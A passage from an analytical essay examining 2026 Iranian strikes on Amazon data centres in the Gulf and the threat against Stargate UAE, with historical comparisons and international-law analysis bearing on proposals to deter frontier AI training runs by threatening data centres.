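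Repairs took far longer than Amazon first suggested. In an early status message, reproduced in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, Amazon estimated at least a day and advised customers to restore their work in other regions, ideally in Europe. It soon warned that recovery would be "prolonged" because of the physical damage, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The Emirati services were still disrupted on 11 March. The Straits Times reports that Amazon's website still showed disruption in the region in September, though later attacks on Bahrain may account for some of that.

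### Later attacks

Amazon reported a new disruption in Bahrain on 23 March and blamed drone activity in the area (Bensinger, *Exclusive-Amazon says AWS's Bahrain region 'disrupted' following drone activity*, 2026). It did not say whether a drone had hit its building or landed nearby (Nation Thailand, *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*). The next day a spokesperson confirmed the disruption to a news agency but gave no details of the location or damage (AFP, *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks*, 2026).

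The evidence for a further strike on 1 April is somewhat better. Pattanaik (2026), in *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*, cites a Financial Times report that an Iranian strike had damaged Amazon's operations in Bahrain. That report relied on one unnamed person. The Bahraini interior ministry confirmed that an Iranian attack had started a fire at a company's premises but did not name the company. On 2 April Amazon's status page listed its Bahraini services at the mildest of three levels of disruption, according to Network World's *Amazon Middle East datacenter suffers second drone hit* (2026). SMEX counts the March and April incidents together as further damage and reports that Amazon expected full restoration to take months.

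Iran also claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai on 2 April, which Dubai's media office denied the same day. Neither statement is conclusive, because both governments had reasons to mislead. DW's *How the Iran war impacts Abu Dhabi's AI plans* (2026) mentions that the investigative group Bellingcat found evidence suggesting that Emirati authorities repeatedly played down or distorted the effects of drone strikes. SMEX also mentions damage to a site in the UAE belonging to Pure DC, a British operator.

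Iran's enemies appear to have attacked data centres too. On 11 March a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a Tehran data centre belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah, according to NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier*. SMEX cites civil society reports of at least two such strikes in Tehran, one of them on a site with reported links to the Revolutionary Guards, which also ran Iran's campaign in the Gulf. These strikes came after Iran's attack on Amazon on 1 March, so that attack cannot have been retaliation in kind. But they made it harder for Washington to argue afterwards that data centres were off limits.

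### Stated reasons and company lists

Iranian state television said that the Guards had attacked the Amazon sites "to identify the role of these centres" in the enemy's military and intelligence work. Just Security says it is unclear how bombing a building could reveal that, and that an attacker has to establish a target's military role before attacking it.

Iran then began naming companies it regarded as targets. About ten days after the first strikes, the Tasnim news agency warned that American companies which had supplied technology to the Israeli military were legitimate targets. The warning listed around 30 sites linked to Google, Microsoft, Palantir, IBM, Nvidia and Oracle. Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) reports that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counted 29 technology facilities in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the Emirates.

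On 14 March the Guards warned the American government to evacuate all American industries from the region. An outlet affiliated with them published the Dubai addresses of several American firms, including the investment company KKR and the consultancies Bain and Boston Consulting Group. On 31 March state media announced that Iran would target a longer list of American companies. The Next Web counts 18, including Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla, and NDTV also names Google, Meta, Oracle, Intel, HP, IBM, Cisco, Dell and Palantir. Nvidia, Oracle and Cisco are partners in Stargate UAE, which Iran threatened three days later.

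As the lists grew, their connection to the war weakened. Tasnim had at least tied its targets to the Israeli military, but it is hard to see what Bain or Tesla contributed to air strikes on Iran. The companies shared a nationality. The lists did not distinguish firms that trained AI models from firms that only had an office in Dubai.

### The threat against Stargate UAE

On 3 April Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari of the Guards released a video threatening the "complete and utter annihilation" of Stargate UAE if the United States carried out President Trump's threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants. According to The Next Web, this was the first time the Guards had named a particular installation for destruction.

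The video opened with a blurred satellite view of the site, then switched to sharp night-vision footage with a caption boasting that nothing could be hidden from Iran. It also showed a map. According to The Straits Times, two people familiar with the project told Reuters that the location, which had not previously been public, was correct. The video was evidence that Iran could find the site, and the strikes on Amazon indicated that it was willing to attack data centres.

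A strike would probably have destroyed less than the $30 billion quoted in headlines, which was the projected cost of the finished site. In April even the first phase was still under construction. The Next Web repeated an unconfirmed figure of up to 500,000 Nvidia chips at the site. That figure cannot be right for a data centre that had not opened, and it matches the yearly supply the Emirates had been expecting under the May 2025 deal. On 9 May the Emirati ambassador in Washington said a first batch of advanced chips had reached the country, Khaleej Times reported. A strike five weeks earlier would have destroyed mostly buildings, which G42 was paying for.

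Trump kept threatening Iranian civilian infrastructure after the video appeared. As of 6 April, ceasefire talks were deadlocked and Iran had not struck the site. A ceasefire was in place by 9 April, and neither side appears to have carried out its threat before then.

There is little evidence that the video deterred Washington. Neither The Next Web nor Small Wars Journal attributes American restraint to the danger to Stargate UAE. Iran was also putting pressure on the United States in other ways, and RUSI considers the closure of the Strait of Hormuz Iran's main means of imposing economic costs. A government worried about oil prices and attacks on its own bases had plenty of reasons to accept a ceasefire without considering an unfinished data centre. The threat may have added to those reasons, but the outcome would probably have been the same without it.

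No later report describes a strike on Stargate UAE. In May the ambassador had promised the first capacity "very soon". In October 2026 an executive at a state-owned Emirati AI company said that work there had "never stopped", and El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described the first phase as almost finished. The company has an interest in reassuring customers, but in late November Epoch AI estimated that the site would open in December, which suggests a delay of months at most. DW reports that the blockades of the Strait of Hormuz, first by Iran and later by the United States, delayed hardware deliveries, so the war may have slowed the project more by disrupting shipping than through the threat.

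The National reported that in October, after the ceasefire, Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of the Revolutionary Guards, warned that Iran could target data centres and AI facilities across the region if the conflict resumed. By then the Emirates were planning to protect the first phase better and spread later phases over several sites.

### Owners, hosts and addressees

The three kinds of Iranian action involved different parties:

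| Iranian action | Owner or user | Host state | Stated reason or condition | Who could have met it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes of 1 March | Amazon | Emirates, Bahrain | To learn how the sites served enemy forces | Nobody, since no demand is known to have come first |
| Company lists in March | American companies | Mainly Gulf states | Links to the Israeli military; later, American companies should leave | The companies, in part |
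| Threat of 3 April | G42 as builder, OpenAI as main user | Emirates | The United States must not bomb power and desalination plants | Washington |

The threat against Stargate UAE was clearly directed at Washington, since only Washington could meet its condition. If Washington had ignored it, the Emirates would have lost the buildings, just as they might if China threatened the site over an American training run.

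The threat was deterrence by punishment. Iran wanted to stop an air campaign, so it threatened an AI project that its opponent would not want to lose. Hendrycks and colleagues envisage the reverse, which is threatening other assets to stop an AI project. Because Iran's aim was to stop the air campaign, it did not matter to Iran what the chips would compute, or whether there were any chips in the building yet.

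Iran's messages to the Gulf governments were much less consistent. Ebrahim Jabbari, a general in the Guards, said Iran would hit all the economic centres in the region. On 8 March President Masoud Pezeshkian apologised for the attacks on neighbouring states and promised there would be no more. The same day a spokesman for Iran's central military headquarters said that any place from which aggression against Iran originated was a legitimate target, and the attacks continued. Later in March, the Iranian government told Human Rights Watch in writing that its operations were aimed at American bases and facilities and were "in no way directed against" the sovereignty of any country in the region.

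A Gulf ruler who wanted to comply would have struggled to work out how. He might have concluded that he should expel American forces, expel American companies or do nothing, depending on which Iranian statement he believed. He would also have had little reason to think that complying would protect his country, because the attacks continued after Iran's president had promised to end them. Israel likewise attacked the Lebanese Amal movement in 2006 even though Amal had offered to stay neutral.

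It matters a great deal for coercion whether Iran's leaders or a more junior commander ordered the strikes on Amazon, although RUSI considers this largely irrelevant to the strategic questions. If local commanders choose the targets, a president cannot credibly promise to spare anyone, so the threatened party gains nothing by giving in.

Amazon had little to offer Iran either. Cloud companies do not publish the names of their customers or where they run each customer's work, so even if the Emirati sites did nothing for any military, Amazon would have found it hard to prove this without breaking confidences. It declined to comment on Iran's claim. Companies could not move their buildings, so they could comply with the demand to leave the region only by abandoning data centres that had taken years and large sums to build. The evacuation warning was formally directed at the American government,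 but the companies would have had to act on it.

### Rival readings of Iran's aim

Iran's military explanation has some basis. Amazon is one of four companies on a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, and Kahn cites reports that American forces used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on AWS, to assess intelligence and identify targets in the war on Iran. But these facts don't show that the work ran in the Gulf. Just Security notes that American rules require cloud contractors to keep government data in the United States or on defence premises unless an official authorises an exception. It reports no known public evidence that any of the warring parties' forces used the damaged sites. If they did, Just Security argues, they more probably ran AI there than stored data, since urgent military tasks benefit from nearby computing.

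RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces were using the data centres. Iran would have welcomed a visible effect on those forces' operations, but could not have counted on one. Even if Iran had guessed correctly, the strikes might have achieved little, because a cloud company can move much of its customers' work to other regions.

Pressure on the Gulf states is a more convincing explanation. They have spent heavily to attract American technology companies, partly by presenting themselves as a neutral and peaceful place to invest, and RUSI argues that the strikes damaged that reputation. The strikes also used up scarce air-defence missiles. On this account, Iran wanted the rulers in Abu Dhabi and Manama to see that hosting American forces harmed their countries. *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus*, published in September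 by the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times, made this argument openly, blaming the Emirates' support for American operations for turning their "high-tech megaprojects into vulnerable targets". The formal letter to Human Rights Watch had denied any such purpose. If Iran hoped to loosen the Emirates' ties with Washington, it failed. In July the United States eased restrictions on chip exports to them as a reward for their support in the war.

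Iran may also have aimed to hurt American companies, and through them President Trump. RUSI observes that attacking any foreign company's data centre would have damaged the Gulf's reputation just as well, and that Alibaba and other Chinese firms operate in the region. American technology companies, however, account for much of the growth of the US stock market. The company lists fit this explanation well, since they included consultancies and consumer brands with no obvious military role. The damage to Pure DC's British-run site fits it less well, though that could have been accidental.

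NDTV republished a more sceptical analysis by Dennis Murphy, a doctoral researcher at Georgia Tech. By his count, four of the thousands of drones and missiles that Iran launched at the Emirates and Bahrain struck data centres. Since airports and hotels were also damaged, he suggests that Iran may have hit the data centres because they were large, fragile and undefended. This is plausible for 1 March, the second day of the war, but it does not explain why Iran then published company names for three weeks and made a video about one building site.

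These explanations can all be partly true, as RUSI notes. The evidence fits best with a campaign to punish those who side with the United States, in which data centres were at first convenient targets and later symbolic ones. The case for a serious military purpose is the weakest, because it relies on Iran's own account and on a military use of the buildings that nobody has shown.

### Limits of the case as evidence about AI deterrence

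The strikes support one premise of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, that data centres are vulnerable to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues had hypersonic missiles in mind, but Iran did lasting damage with slow, relatively cheap drones, in a country that said it was intercepting over 90% of incoming attacks. The Amazon buildings had guards, fences and cameras, which are meant to protect against intruders. Dedicated air defences might have stopped the drones, so data centres that have them may be less exposed.

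The strikes are much weaker evidence of whether a great power would make such a threat in peacetime. When Iran hit the Amazon sites, the United States and Israel were already bombing it. The United States could still escalate, but Iran did not have to fear that the strikes would start a war. A Chinese government that attacked an American-operated data centre in Abu Dhabi during peacetime would risk war, damage to its trade and possibly a nuclear confrontation. A threat from Beijing would also have to be believable to people who knew how much more China stood to lose than Iran did.

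Iran's demand was also unusually simple. Iran would have noticed at once if a power plant had been bombed, and Washington could comply by doing nothing. Iran did not have to detect a hidden training run, define a red line for it or confirm that it had stopped. Even if the video influenced Trump, that would not show that a threat about AI training could work in the same way.

The outages are an imperfect guide to the loss of a frontier training site, and they do not show how long such a loss would set back a developer. Amazon's Emirati data centres ran separate jobs for many customers, and other regions could take over those jobs. A strike could interrupt a large training run all at once, but a developer with enough chips elsewhere could resume it from a saved copy. By contrast, a Gulf bank whose only data were in the damaged buildings would have been in serious trouble.

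How the United States would respond to losing an important AI site also remains unknown. The buildings damaged on 1 March were ordinary cloud facilities, and the United States was already fighting Iran, which had attacked them. Stargate UAE was not hit during the war. If Iran had destroyed it with the full two million chips' worth of computing installed, American leaders would have had to decide whether that called for more than the air campaign they were already conducting.

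## Earlier threats against private facilities in third countries

Iran was already fighting the United States when it threatened Stargate UAE. Three other disputes show how states have treated private property abroad in different circumstances: the American strike on a Sudanese medicine factory in 1998, Russia's warnings to companies that help Ukraine, and American talk of destroying Taiwan's chip factories if China invaded.

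### The Al-Shifa factory in Sudan

On 7 August 1998 Osama bin Laden's network, al-Qaeda, bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania and killed hundreds of people. On 20 August the United States fired missiles at a training camp in Afghanistan and at the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. President Clinton said that the factory was associated with bin Laden's network and helped to make materials for chemical weapons. He told Congress that the strikes would "prevent and deter" further attacks, so the deterrent message was aimed at bin Laden's network. The federal appeals court's account of the strike in *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company v. United States of America* (D.C. Circuit, 2010) includes no earlier demand to the factory's owner or to the Sudanese government.

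Sudan had already expelled bin Laden in 1996 under American pressure, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Sudanese factory destroyed by US now a shrine*, so triadic coercion had apparently worked. After the strike, the State Department maintained that bin Laden still had extensive ties to the Sudanese government and its industry. If that was wrong, Sudan lost the factory even though it had done what the United States asked.

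The American case rested on intercepted communications and a soil sample from near the factory. Officials said the sample contained EMPTA, a chemical whose only known use was in making the nerve agent VX. Rouhi (1999) reported in *Analytical credibility* that the sample was supposedly two months old at the time of the strike and that officials released few details about it. According to Human Rights Watch, Washington refused to let an independent laboratory test the sample and rejected Sudan's call for a Security Council investigation. The Los Angeles Times (1998) noted that the factory was not among the Sudanese sites outsiders had previously suspected of chemical weapons work. On the eve of the strike, CIA director George Tenet told Clinton that the agency was still trying to "close the intelligence gaps on this target".

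The owner hired investigators, who took samples from 13 places in the ruins, including an intact septic tank that collected chemicals from the whole factory. They found neither EMPTA nor its breakdown product, according to WSWS (1999), a socialist news site. Clinton's advisers continued to defend the decision, and the New York Review of Books published a defence citing later trial testimony that al-Qaeda had worked on chemical weapons in Khartoum. That testimony does not show that this factory made them. The 9/11 Commission found no independent evidence to support the CIA's assessment, which remains unproven.

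Washington also seems to have been wrong about who owned the factory. A State Department fact sheet, quoted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Strikes Afghanistan and Sudan, Claims Sudanese Target CW-Related* (1998), called it "Sudanese Government-controlled". It belonged to Salah Idris, a citizen of both Saudi Arabia and Sudan, who says American officials learned this only after the strike, within three days. His lawyers later conceded that the owner's identity did not affect Clinton's decision. According to an unofficial transcript on RRojas Databank of a 9/11 Commission hearing, Clinton decided against striking a second Sudanese business that officials believed bin Laden owned, which also suggests that ownership did not decide what he struck.

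Sudan responded diplomatically. It asked the United Nations to inspect the ruins and in December sent it an American researcher's study of the evidence. Britain, France, Germany and Canada approved of the strikes to varying degrees, while Russian President Yeltsin said he was "outraged".

Idris sought compensation from the CIA and the courts, and got nothing. In 2000 he sued the American government for $50 million in the Court of Federal Claims, citing the constitutional rule that the government must pay for private property it takes. The court dismissed the case in 2003 because the rule does not cover property the president has designated as enemy property. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2004, holding that judges may not supervise such designations abroad, and the Supreme Court declined the case the next year. A bill in Congress to compensate those who had lost property never left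 committee.

In a second suit, Idris sought damages for negligence and trespass, a declaration that the refusal to compensate him broke international law, and a retraction of officials' claims that linked him to bin Laden. He had dropped the demand for money by June 2010, when nine judges of the D.C. Circuit unanimously ruled against him, though four would have relied on a different ground. The majority applied the political question doctrine, under which courts do not review choices that the Constitution leaves to the president and Congress. The judges said they were not implying that the strike had been justified. The Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal in January 2011, and CBS News' *Court Won't Reconsider Sudan Lawsuit Dismissal* reports that the owners never received compensation.

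These rulings would weaken any claim by G42 if the United States destroyed its chips in Abu Dhabi. The 2004 decision concerned foreigners' property outside the United States, and the US Department of Justice's brief, *El-Shifa Pharm. v. United States*, also argued that foreigners living abroad have no constitutional right to compensation for such property. An American owner could contest that argument, so G42's plan to become a US company would have some legal value. But no owner, American or foreign, could expect an American court to review the choice of target.

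### Russia's warning about commercial satellites

On 26 October 2022 Konstantin Vorontsov, a Russian arms-control diplomat, told a United Nations committee that the United States and its allies were using civilian space systems in the war in Ukraine. "Quasi-civil infrastructure may be a legitimate target for a retaliation strike," he said, according to the English version from the Russian state agency TASS. SpaceNews translated the phrase as "may become a legitimate target for retaliation", which is also conditional.

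Vorontsov reportedly named no company. The Moscow Times' *Russia Says U.S. Satellites Assisting Ukraine Are 'Legitimate' Targets* (2022) mentioned SpaceX's Starlink internet service and the satellite-imaging companies Maxar and Planet Labs as private systems that had proved critical to Ukraine. All three companies were American, so the threat was most naturally aimed at Washington, although each company could also have complied by cutting Ukraine off. Satellites have no host state, so no third country was in the position the UAE is in as host of Stargate UAE. Another Russian diplomat, Yermakov, repeated the warning around the time of the next General Assembly and called the use of such satellites "tantamount to indirect participation in armed conflicts".

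Russia had already interfered with commercial systems before Vorontsov spoke in October 2022. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed it for hacking the satellite network of Viasat, another American company, as the invasion began that February. Vorontsov's warning raised the possibility of more destructive attacks, but Russia is not known to have destroyed a commercial satellite.

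### Russia's list of European drone makers

The later threat was much more specific. On 15 April 2026 the Russian defence ministry published the names and addresses of 21 enterprises that it said made drones or components for Ukraine. According to Meduza's *Russia’s Defense Ministry publishes list of European drone manufacturers* (2026), 11 were branches of Ukrainian companies in cities such as London, Munich and Riga, and 10 were foreign component makers. The list covered 12 countries, including Turkey and Israel. Germany had just agreed a €4 billion military aid package for Ukraine, and Italy was discussing joint drone production, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Growls at European Drone Makers*.

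The ministry said that "the European public" should know the addresses and understand what was endangering its security, as bne IntelliNews' *Russia publishes European address of Ukrainian drone-makers* (2026) reported. The ministry presumably wanted voters to press their governments to stop the production. Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, went further on X. He called the addresses "a list of potential targets for the Russian armed forces" and wrote that the timing of any strikes "depends on what comes next" (TASS, *Medvedev says UAV manufacturers in Europe may be targeted now*). Brussels Signal (2026) noted that Russia had not formally designated the sites as military targets. The government could therefore frighten the companies' neighbours without committing itself to an attack.

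In July Germany's domestic intelligence agency issued security guidance to arms companies that mentioned both the list and Medvedev's post. Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the Russian government's newspaper, reported in *Контрразведка Германии опубликовала инструкцию для компаний ВПК* (2026) that three of the listed enterprises were registered in Germany and that the agency considered the danger to firms working with Ukraine to be high. The agency was advising companies on their safety, not telling them to stop production.

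As of October 2026, Russia does not appear to have carried out a military strike on any of the listed sites, though covert sabotage is harder to rule out. On 7 October the Russian diplomat Zhdanova said the sites remained "in the centre of attention" (RIA Novosti, *Жданова*, 2026).

Eleven of the 12 countries on the list belong to NATO. Russia regularly bombs arms factories inside Ukraine, but a Ukrainian company that opens a branch in Munich or Riga gains a much stronger protector there, an alliance that includes three nuclear powers. Moving production abroad seems to have protected these companies. A data centre could become safer or less safe by moving abroad, depending on which country would defend it. A rival may doubt that Washington would respond as strongly to an attack on an American developer's data centre in Abu Dhabi as to one on American soil.

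### American talk of destroying Taiwan's chip factories

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced chips. In *Broken Nest*, published in the US Army War College's journal, the American academics McKinney and Harris (2021) proposed using this to deter a Chinese invasion. They argued that American military threats were losing their effect and that China might win a war over the island, so Taiwan should threaten to destroy its own chip industry as soon as an invasion began. At the time, China produced only about 6% of the chips it used, so the loss would hurt its economy badly. In an extract on Hot Air's *Army War College suggests 'Broken Nest' strategy for deterring a Chinese invasion* (2022), they say the plan's advantage is that it does not depend on American willingness to fight.

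The plan was to deter Beijing by punishment. China's Taiwan Affairs Office answered in December 2021 that unification was not about TSMC. It had reason to say this whether or not it was true, but the threat of losing the factories deters China only if its leaders care enough about chips to give up taking the island. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* objects that Taiwan would also need chips for its own missiles, and favors threatening China with a chip embargo instead.

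McKinney and Harris would have left the destruction to Taiwan, but some Americans discussed having the United States do it. In October 2022 Bloomberg reported, citing an unnamed official, that the White House had a contingency plan to evacuate TSMC's engineers and destroy its factories. Taiwan's national security chief denied that any such plans were under way, according to Taiwan News. On 3 May 2023 Seth Moulton, a Democratic congressman, told a conference that one idea for deterrence was to make clear to China that "if you invade Taiwan, we're gonna blow up TSMC". According to the fuller quotation in the Liberty Times, he gave this as an example and "not because that's necessarily the best strategy". Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official, immediately objected.

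Moulton's threat was addressed to Beijing and was supposed to help Taiwan. Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, replied on 8 May that the armed forces had a duty to defend the island and "will not tolerate any others blowing up our facilities" (*Taiwan Says Its Military Won’t Let the US Blow Up Semiconductor Factories*, 2023). The foreign minister blamed Chinese "cognitive warfare" for distorted reports. Hioe (2023), a Taiwanese commentator, argued that an American attack on TSMC would be an act of war that Taiwan would resist, and that Moulton's remark would help the opposition camp and Chinese propaganda.

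Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had already suggested in a 2022 television interview that nobody needed to bomb the company's factories to keep China from using them. He said an invasion would leave them unable to operate because they depended on constant contact with suppliers abroad.

Support for the idea continued after Chiu's reply. Tom's Hardware reported that Elbridge Colby, President Trump's nominee for the Pentagon's top policy post, favoured destroying the factories in an invasion and did not want to leave the job to Taiwan. He wanted to keep China from capturing the factories, which is deterrence by denial. China has not invaded, and no American administration has publicly adopted the threat.

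### Compared with a threat against a training run

The Sudanese case is the most similar to the problem of detecting a training run. Outsiders could not easily tell whether the factory made only medicines, just as they could not tell whether a data centre only served models. But chemists could test the factory's septic tank, whereas the wreckage of a data centre might hold no evidence of what its chips had computed. Russia can more easily identify what it objects to, since drones and satellite images turn up on the battlefield. There is also no dispute about what TSMC makes.

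Sudan was also a much easier target for the United States than Stargate UAE would be for China. No outside power guaranteed Sudan's security, and several of America's allies supported the strike. Russia has threatened property whose host or home states are nuclear powers or their allies, but it has not openly attacked that property, even though it believes the companies are helping to kill its soldiers. Iran hit American property in a protected country, but only once it was at war with the protector. These cases are too few to establish a rule, and some of the threats may never have been serious. Still, they give little reason to expect a state to bomb a company's data centre in peacetime if a nuclear power is prepared to defend it.

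Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction could answer that the stakes would be higher. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a rival's superintelligence to threaten China's survival, while a drone factory in Munich does not threaten Russia's. Their argument depends on Chinese leaders believing in that threat before the training run finishes, and accepting the risk of war because of it. Clinton acted on weak evidence in 1998, but an attack had already killed hundreds of people, whereas Chinese leaders would have only a forecast of harm.

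A company's data centre in a weak neutral country would be a closer parallel to Al-Shifa, especially if a coalition enforcing a ban on frontier AI wanted it closed. The strike on Al-Shifa shows that a powerful state may attack such a site without first making a demand, so the host and owner may have no chance to comply. Secrecy has military advantages, but it would deprive the coalition of the chance to get the site closed without an attack.

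The Taiwanese proposals had a clearer red line than any threat against a training run, since an invasion is unmistakable. They also suggest that a guarantor might want to destroy the site it protects, a possibility Hendrycks and colleagues do not consider. If Washington feared that an enemy was about to capture the chips in Abu Dhabi, it might prefer to see them destroyed. The Emirati government would have as much reason to object as Taiwan did.

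## When an attack on a company's property counts as an attack on a state

Two articles of the United Nations Charter govern most of this question. Article 2(4) requires member states to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against the territory or political independence of any state. Article 51 allows a state that suffers an armed attack, meaning a grave use of force, to defend itself, alone or with others, until the Security Council has taken the necessary measures. Neither article mentions companies, so if a missile destroys a company's data centre, lawyers have to work out which state, if any, has suffered the attack.

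### The host state

If China bombed Stargate UAE, it would be using force on Emirati territory and therefore against the Emirates, whether G42, Oracle or a Canadian pension fund owned the buildings. The Emirati government could defend itself and ask other states to help defend it, which lawyers call collective self-defence. The Emirates would have a legal complaint unless it had agreed to the strike.

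Governments took this view of Iran's strikes in 2026. On 11 March the Security Council adopted a resolution that Bahrain had drafted on behalf of the Gulf monarchies and Jordan, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2817* (2026). The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2817* (2026) deplored Iran's "armed attacks" and affirmed the right of individual or collective self-defence. Thirteen members voted for it and two abstained, according to The New Arab's *UN Security Council demands Iran halt attacks on Gulf states*. Iran's ambassador called it a "blatant misuse" of the Council because it left out the American and Israeli strikes on Iran. Britain was already citing self-defence as its legal basis for countering Iran's attacks, while refusing to join the offensive against Iran, according to Just Security's *The United Kingdom’s Use of Force Against Iran*.

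The Council was judging a campaign of thousands of drones and missiles, so its vote does not settle whether the strikes on two Amazon buildings would have been an armed attack by themselves. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, held that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks. No court has decided whether an attack on a data centre is grave enough. Missile strikes that destroyed a site worth tens of billions of dollars very probably would be, but covert sabotage that left a model slightly weaker than its developer expected very probably would not. American government lawyers have long rejected the distinction and claim a right of self-defence against any unlawful use of force.

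A host state can weaken its position by helping another state's war. Under the UN General Assembly's Definition of Aggression, a state commits aggression if it lets another state use its territory to attack a third. Iranian officials used similar reasoning when they called any territory "utilized to support aggressors" a legitimate target, according to *Gulf States and Iran* (2026), an article on the international-law blog Opinio Juris. But the definition applies only if the other state actually uses the territory for an attack. The Gulf states insisted that no attack on Iran had come from their territory, and Just Security found no sign that they had allowed one.

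Lawyers disagree more about the American bases in the Gulf. Marko Milanovic, a law professor at the University of Reading, told Middle East Eye that Iran had exceeded lawful self-defence, partly because it hit bases that had played no role in the attacks on it. He concluded that other states could lawfully help to repel Iran's strikes, according to Opinio Juris' *Attacking Foreign Bases in Self-Defence* (2026). Opinio Juris' *The Best Available Self-Defense* (2026) instead treats the bases as American military objectives, which Iran could strike if it took enough care to protect the local population. But the article calls the strikes on a gas complex in Abu Dhabi and a hotel in Dubai "indefensible", because the Emirates had not attacked Iran.

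On that reasoning, Amazon's buildings belong in the same category as the gas complex and the hotel unless they were serving the attacks on Iran. A host state that only lets a foreign company train a model is even further from committing aggression, because training a model is not an attack.

### The owner's home state and the Oil Platforms case

The United States might also want to treat the destruction of an American company's data centre abroad as an attack on itself. The closest authority is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Oil Platforms* (2003), which arose from the Iran-Iraq war of the 1980s, when both sides attacked shipping in the Gulf. The US Navy attacked three Iranian offshore oil complexes in response to a missile that hit a tanker in October 1987 and a mine that damaged an American warship in April 1988. Iran sued in 1992, and the United States argued that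 it had acted in self-defence.

The judges held that the United States had to prove four things:

1. Iran was responsible for attacks on the United States itself.
2. Those attacks were grave enough to count as armed attacks.
3. The American response was necessary and proportionate.
4. The platforms were legitimate military targets.

The missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker that had switched to the American flag, and injured six crew members near a Kuwaiti oil terminal. Iran denied firing it and suggested that Iraq had. The United States had no fragments of the missile, and the judges found its satellite pictures too unclear to show an Iranian launch site. A Kuwaiti officer said he had seen the missile pass overhead, but he gave his statement ten years later, and the Arabic version left out the direction of flight. The judges held that the United States had failed to prove that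 Iran fired the missile, and they did not decide who had.

They also gave little weight to the shipping and defence publications that had blamed Iran, because nobody had shown what evidence those reports relied on. A government that wanted to retaliate for an unclaimed strike on a data centre would need better proof than press reports that agree.

The United States also relied on a series of other incidents, including mines that struck the American-flagged *Bridgeton* and the American-owned *Texaco Caribbean*. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that Iran was responsible for all of them, but held that even taken together they did not seem to be an armed attack on the United States. One reason was that nobody had shown that Iran was specifically targeting American ships. A missile fired from more than 100 kilometres away could only have been set to hit something in Kuwaiti waters,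 not the *Sea Isle City* itself. The *Texaco Caribbean*, whoever owned it, was not flying the flag of the United States, so an attack on it was "not in itself to be equated with an attack on that State".

A building has no flag, so the nearest equivalent is the territory it stands on. By that comparison, an American-owned data centre in Abu Dhabi resembles the *Texaco Caribbean*, an American-owned ship that sailed under Panama's flag. The attacker's intended target would be easier to prove than it was for the ship, particularly if the attacking government had published a list of American companies beforehand. But the judges treated the flag as a separate point, so a strike on the data centre would probably not count as an attack on the United States even if that intent were clear.

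The words "in itself" leave Washington some room to argue that repeated, deliberate strikes on its companies, combined with attacks on its troops, add up to an armed attack on the United States. Its case would be much stronger if the American military ran the site. The judges accepted that mining a single warship might be enough to justify self-defence, though they found the evidence against Iran inconclusive in that case too.

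Washington would have a stronger legal case if the Emirates asked for its help. In the 1980s the United States did not claim to be defending the neutral states whose ships had come under attack, and the judges noted that such a claim would have required a request from the victim state. If the Emirates preferred to settle quietly with the attacker and did not ask, Washington would have to rely on the weaker claim that it had itself been attacked. Governments sometimes act on weak legal claims, but allies may want a stronger one before joining.

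The United States' self-defence argument would have failed even with proof of an armed attack. It had complained to Iran repeatedly about mines but apparently never about military activity on the platforms, which suggested to the judges that it had not seen attacking them as necessary. A state that bombed a data centre without first objecting to the work done there would invite the same conclusion. Making a demand first therefore has legal as well as strategic value, though the United States seems not to have made one before it struck Al-Shifa. The judges also found the 1988 attacks disproportionate, because they were part of an operation that destroyed two Iranian frigates in response to a mine that had damaged one American ship and killed nobody.

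The authority of these findings is open to dispute. The court could rule only on disputes under a 1955 treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries, and it rejected Iran's claim for compensation because the attacks had not breached the treaty's guarantee of free trade. Several judges objected that the majority should not have included a ruling on self-defence in its formal decision. Ochoa-Ruiz and Salamanca-Aguado, in *The Contribution of the ICJ Judgment of 6 November 2003*, defend the majority's use of the Charter standard but wish the court had set out the limits of self-defence more forcefully. They argue that a state that suffers a lesser attack should go to the Security Council rather than use force. Judge Bruno Simma would have allowed limited military measures in such cases.

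### Which state can claim for a damaged company

A state can also seek compensation for harm to its companies without using force. The leading case concerns Barcelona Traction, a Canadian company with subsidiaries in Spain. A Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948, and Belgium, which said Belgians held 88% of the shares, sued Spain on their behalf. The International Court of Justice rejected the claim in 1970, by fifteen votes to one according to the court's summary.

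The judges reasoned that a company is legally separate from its shareholders, so harm to the company may cost them or its creditors money without violating their rights. The right to claim belongs to the company's national state, traditionally the one where it is incorporated and has its registered office. Canada had taken up the company's case for some years and then stopped, but this did not pass the right to Belgium, because a state may decide for itself how far to protect a company. The judges also feared that competing claims would cause confusion if every shareholder's government could bring one, since the owner of 1% would have as good a case as the owner of 90%.

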